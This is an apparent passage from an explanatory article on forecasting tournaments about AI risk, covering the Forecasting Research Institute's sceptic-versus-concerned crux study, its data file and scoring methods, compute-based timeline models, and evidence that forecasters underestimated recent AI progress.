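Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worries but would not change the median sceptic's view. Two popular topics, whether US growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing before release, were useless as cruxes because their value of information (VOI) was zero for the median person in both groups.

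Participants also disagreed about what it would mean for AI risk if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no change. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

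The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both expected AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

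The sceptics offered several reasons for the long delay. Important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills might lag behind mental ones. Societies might also decide against using powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned.

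Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, led with this result.

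This question covers a wider range of outcomes and a longer period than the original. Widening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from more than a hundredfold to less than fivefold, but leaves a gap of 27 percentage points. The gap closes only when the period is also extended. Even then, the similar totals reflect different outcomes. The concerned mostly feared extinction this century, while the sceptics gave slightly higher chances than the concerned to a future in which AI makes life miserable. The two groups would therefore still give very different advice to someone deciding what to do in the next decade.

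### Is it really about AI?

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from more general views about the world. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected AI more intelligent than humans to be dangerous to them too. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

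This fits what participants wrote, but the study can't establish it because everyone discussed only one subject. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's post objected that people concerned about AI may trust long theoretical arguments only when the topic is AI, which would look more like special pleading than a worldview. Another commenter thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone predicting a break with history needs theory to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the record.

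In a third reply, a commenter accepted this but thought it counted against the people concerned about AI risk. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them, and that this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. The commenter added that the sceptics had less to lose by changing their minds. The failure to persuade good forecasters is a fair reason for doubt, although their records come mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two.

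### The data, and how far they reach

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository on GitHub contains the study's code and a file of forecasts, FORECASTS.csv, with one row for each participant and crux:

| Column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| person | The participant's alias |
| Camp | Sceptical or concerned |
| ID | Short name of the crux |
| PU | Probability of U |
| Pc | Probability that the crux event happens |
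| PUc | Probability of U if it does |

Probabilities are decimals, so 0.03 means 3%. The README describes PU as the probability of extinction, but the study's question was about existential catastrophe, which is broader. A person's PU can differ between rows because people changed their minds during the study. The data has no column for the risk if the crux event doesn't happen, so users have to calculate it as (PU − Pc × PUc) / (1 − Pc). For Yael this gives the 19.4% in the table above. A negative result means the person's answers contradict one another. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

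The rankings of cruxes are unreliable because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, they found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. More time to think could also reverse an answer. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group said that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise their median risk estimate to 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, they said 17%. People also may not know what will change their minds. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of the policy response.

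A more important limitation is that FRI chose the groups because they disagreed. The concerned group's 25% is far above the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction. The study therefore compares two extremes of the debate, and the gap between typical experts and superforecasters may have other causes. The funder's staff also helped choose the concerned participants and the sceptics' reading, so different advocates might have made a different case.

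The wording of the cruxes is also a problem. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post argued that one criterion in the evaluator question was much harder to meet than the others, because frontier models depend on specialised hardware and the task would take a team of human engineers.

### Since 2023

The study has since appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The main addition is peer review. The article condenses a report of more than 100 pages into 17, and the subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

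At least one crux event appears to have happened. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof of it that month, found with the company's AI model Claude. The communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that prompts to an AI system identified the key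 pieces of the solution. Alpöge's account suggests that they did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group had, with median forecasts of 20% and 10%. But neither group expected it to matter much. The concerned group's median forecast of the risk was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the question had no value of information for the median sceptic.

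The groups also disagreed about whether an AI will forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions, and this crux may resolve soon. The concerned put the chance at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The evaluator question, the one most likely to bring the groups together, can't resolve negatively until the end of 2030.

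## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions in a 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology.

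### Scores and comparisons

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions, but many XPT questions asked for a quantity, such as a price, and forecasters answered with several percentiles. A common proper scoring rule for percentiles is the quantile loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability τ that the outcome will be no higher than q, and the outcome turns out to be x. The penalty is

$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,(x-q) & \text{if } x \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-x) & \text{if } x < q \end{cases}$$

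For a median, τ is 0.5 and the penalty is half the distance from the truth. For a 95th percentile, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below, so forecasters who make their ranges too narrow score worse.

A penalty in dollars per kilogram can't be averaged with one in tonnes. The usual remedy is to standardise the scores by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below a typical score. FRI reports accuracy in these units. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median did better than 84% of people.

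FRI compared the participants with a sample of the educated public and with two mechanical rules. The no-change rule predicts that things will stay as they are, and the trend rule extends the current trend. FRI also scored the participants' median forecast as if it came from a single forecaster.

### Too low on AI, too high on green technology

These are the probabilities that each group gave to what AI systems achieved:

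| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

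About one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Here, all four events happened. If they were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four. At the other extreme, if the least likely event guaranteed the rest, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts' forecasts therefore fit the results better by a factor of between 4 and 65, but both groups seem to have underestimated AI's abilities.

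The experts' forecasts about green technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

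In these examples, the experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This helped the AI experts' accuracy and hurt the climate experts', which partly explains why the groups tied overall. A lead on a few questions also has little effect on the overall average. A group that was half a standard deviation ahead on four questions and level on the other 34 would lead by only 0.05 standard deviations overall. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and forecasters' scores on these barely differed.

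The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Better than the public, no better than a ruler

The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This suggests that the questions were not too random to reveal skill, which could otherwise have explained a tie. Some of the gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to work on their answers.

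The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Medians help because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. They can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, so the median superforecaster was still badly wrong about AI.

Individual participants beat neither the no-change rule nor the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about improbable events that did not occur or variables that change slowly. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either, but there is weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule.

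This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that months of research and debate would add much to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends, but it also reflects a limitation of the test. A rule that always predicts no nuclear attack is right every time until an attack happens. The XPT's questions about 2100 are about whether history will break with its past pattern, and accuracy on questions where "no change" does well can't show who would foresee such a break.

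### Accuracy and views on extinction

FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower forecasts of long-term risk. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's median forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out the simplest explanations of the disagreement, in which one side is much worse at forecasting. It also weakens the sceptics' argument from reciprocal scoring, because participants who predicted events more accurately did not reliably give lower estimates of extinction risk.

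It doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. Thirty-eight questions, several of which depend on the same trends, give only a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If reliability is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people. So a modest link between skill and views on risk could easily go unnoticed.

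An overall score also combines accuracy on different subjects. Being able to forecast the price of hydrogen is little help in judging whether AI will escape human control, so accuracy on the AI questions would be a more relevant test. As groups, the AI experts were both more accurate on the benchmarks and more worried about extinction. This is some evidence in their favour, but both results could come from expecting rapid AI progress. That expectation would have improved their scores during a period of rapid progress, and would probably have made them more worried too, whether or not they understood the danger better than others. Fast progress also doesn't settle how large the risk is. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study expected AI to outperform humans by 2100 and still thought the risk was tiny.

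### From computing costs to dates for powerful AI

XPT participants also forecast the inputs to AI progress. In 2023, FRI put these forecasts into two models of when the world might have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built the older model in 2020. It uses comparisons with biology, such as the computation performed by a human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system. It then estimates when someone could afford that much. The date depends on the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' medians:

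| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computing needed | 1.6 | 2 to 3.5 |

Small differences in doubling times compound. Over 15 years, falling prices and rising spending would together make the largest training run about 4,000 times bigger at Cotra's rates, but about 44 times bigger at the superforecasters' rates. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI is about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020, updated to 2040 in 2022.

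The second model, the Direct Approach from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power. Hadshar found a median date of 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with those of the XPT's experts and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending was again the largest source of the difference. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6% to 11% for the superforecasters.

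Participants in the XPT did not necessarily believe these dates. In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year, which was the survey's definition of transformative AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070 and Epoch's gives 53%. The superforecasters evidently doubted the models as well as the pace of spending. Their direct answers were not fully consistent, because they gave the same event only a 3% chance by 2100.

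The XPT's forecasts of training spending and computing prices soon proved inaccurate. Epoch estimated that the largest training run had already cost $60 million by 2023, while superforecasters had predicted $35 million for 2024. At the growth rate their forecasts implied, spending would have reached $60 million in about 2031. The experts' median for 2024 was closer, at $60 million, but only matched Epoch's estimate for 2023. Computing also became cheaper than the superforecasters expected, and by 2023 the price was already outside their 90% range for 2024. Part of the gap between their price forecasts and Cotra's comes from the wording, since the XPT asked about retail prices and Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* judged Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 a bit too aggressive and the XPT's spending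 forecasts much too conservative.

The teams' rationales help explain the errors. One team noted that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had released that spring. Others thought technology companies might no longer be able to raise money easily. Some used old data and forecast future prices higher than buyers were already paying. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants had not seen the investment boom that followed.

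Correcting the spending forecasts would make the models' dates earlier, but it wouldn't settle when transformative AI will arrive. Hadshar notes that Cotra's model is very sensitive to its estimate of how much computing transformative AI requires, which the XPT didn't ask about. If that requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines.

### Do forecasters still underestimate AI?

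Forecasters have made similar errors on AI benchmarks outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH, where the results fell far into the upper tail of their predictions.

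FRI now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported early results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, finding that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

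In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, many of them from LEAP. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by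 the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July.

Todd chose which forecasts to review and had already argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive by 2030, so his sample isn't neutral. But the Forecasting Research Institute's own results also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, when AI could manage 1.5 hours at the survey's opening. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had made most of the progress predicted for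 the next eight months in under three weeks.

Superforecasters have also been changing their minds faster than experts. In LEAP, the same people rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, so the superforecasters' average is now only slightly lower. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. LEAP's panels are different from the XPT's, so these results don't show that the tournament's sceptics have changed their minds, and people can expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to kill people.

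Some forecasters have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on a software engineering test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test. Their biggest miss was on revenue, where they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year and the total was $30.4 billion.

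Forecasts can also overestimate AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts AI progressing from coding assistants to superintelligence within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output and employment by now. The underestimates mainly concern what AI systems can do and how much customers pay for them.

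### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the size of the labour force in rich countries. The climate questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and the two technologies that forecasters overestimated for 2024. Others cover casualties from nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

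One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The answer depends on one person's judgement and his willingness to state it, so it is an odd measure of technology. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought "no" was much more likely.
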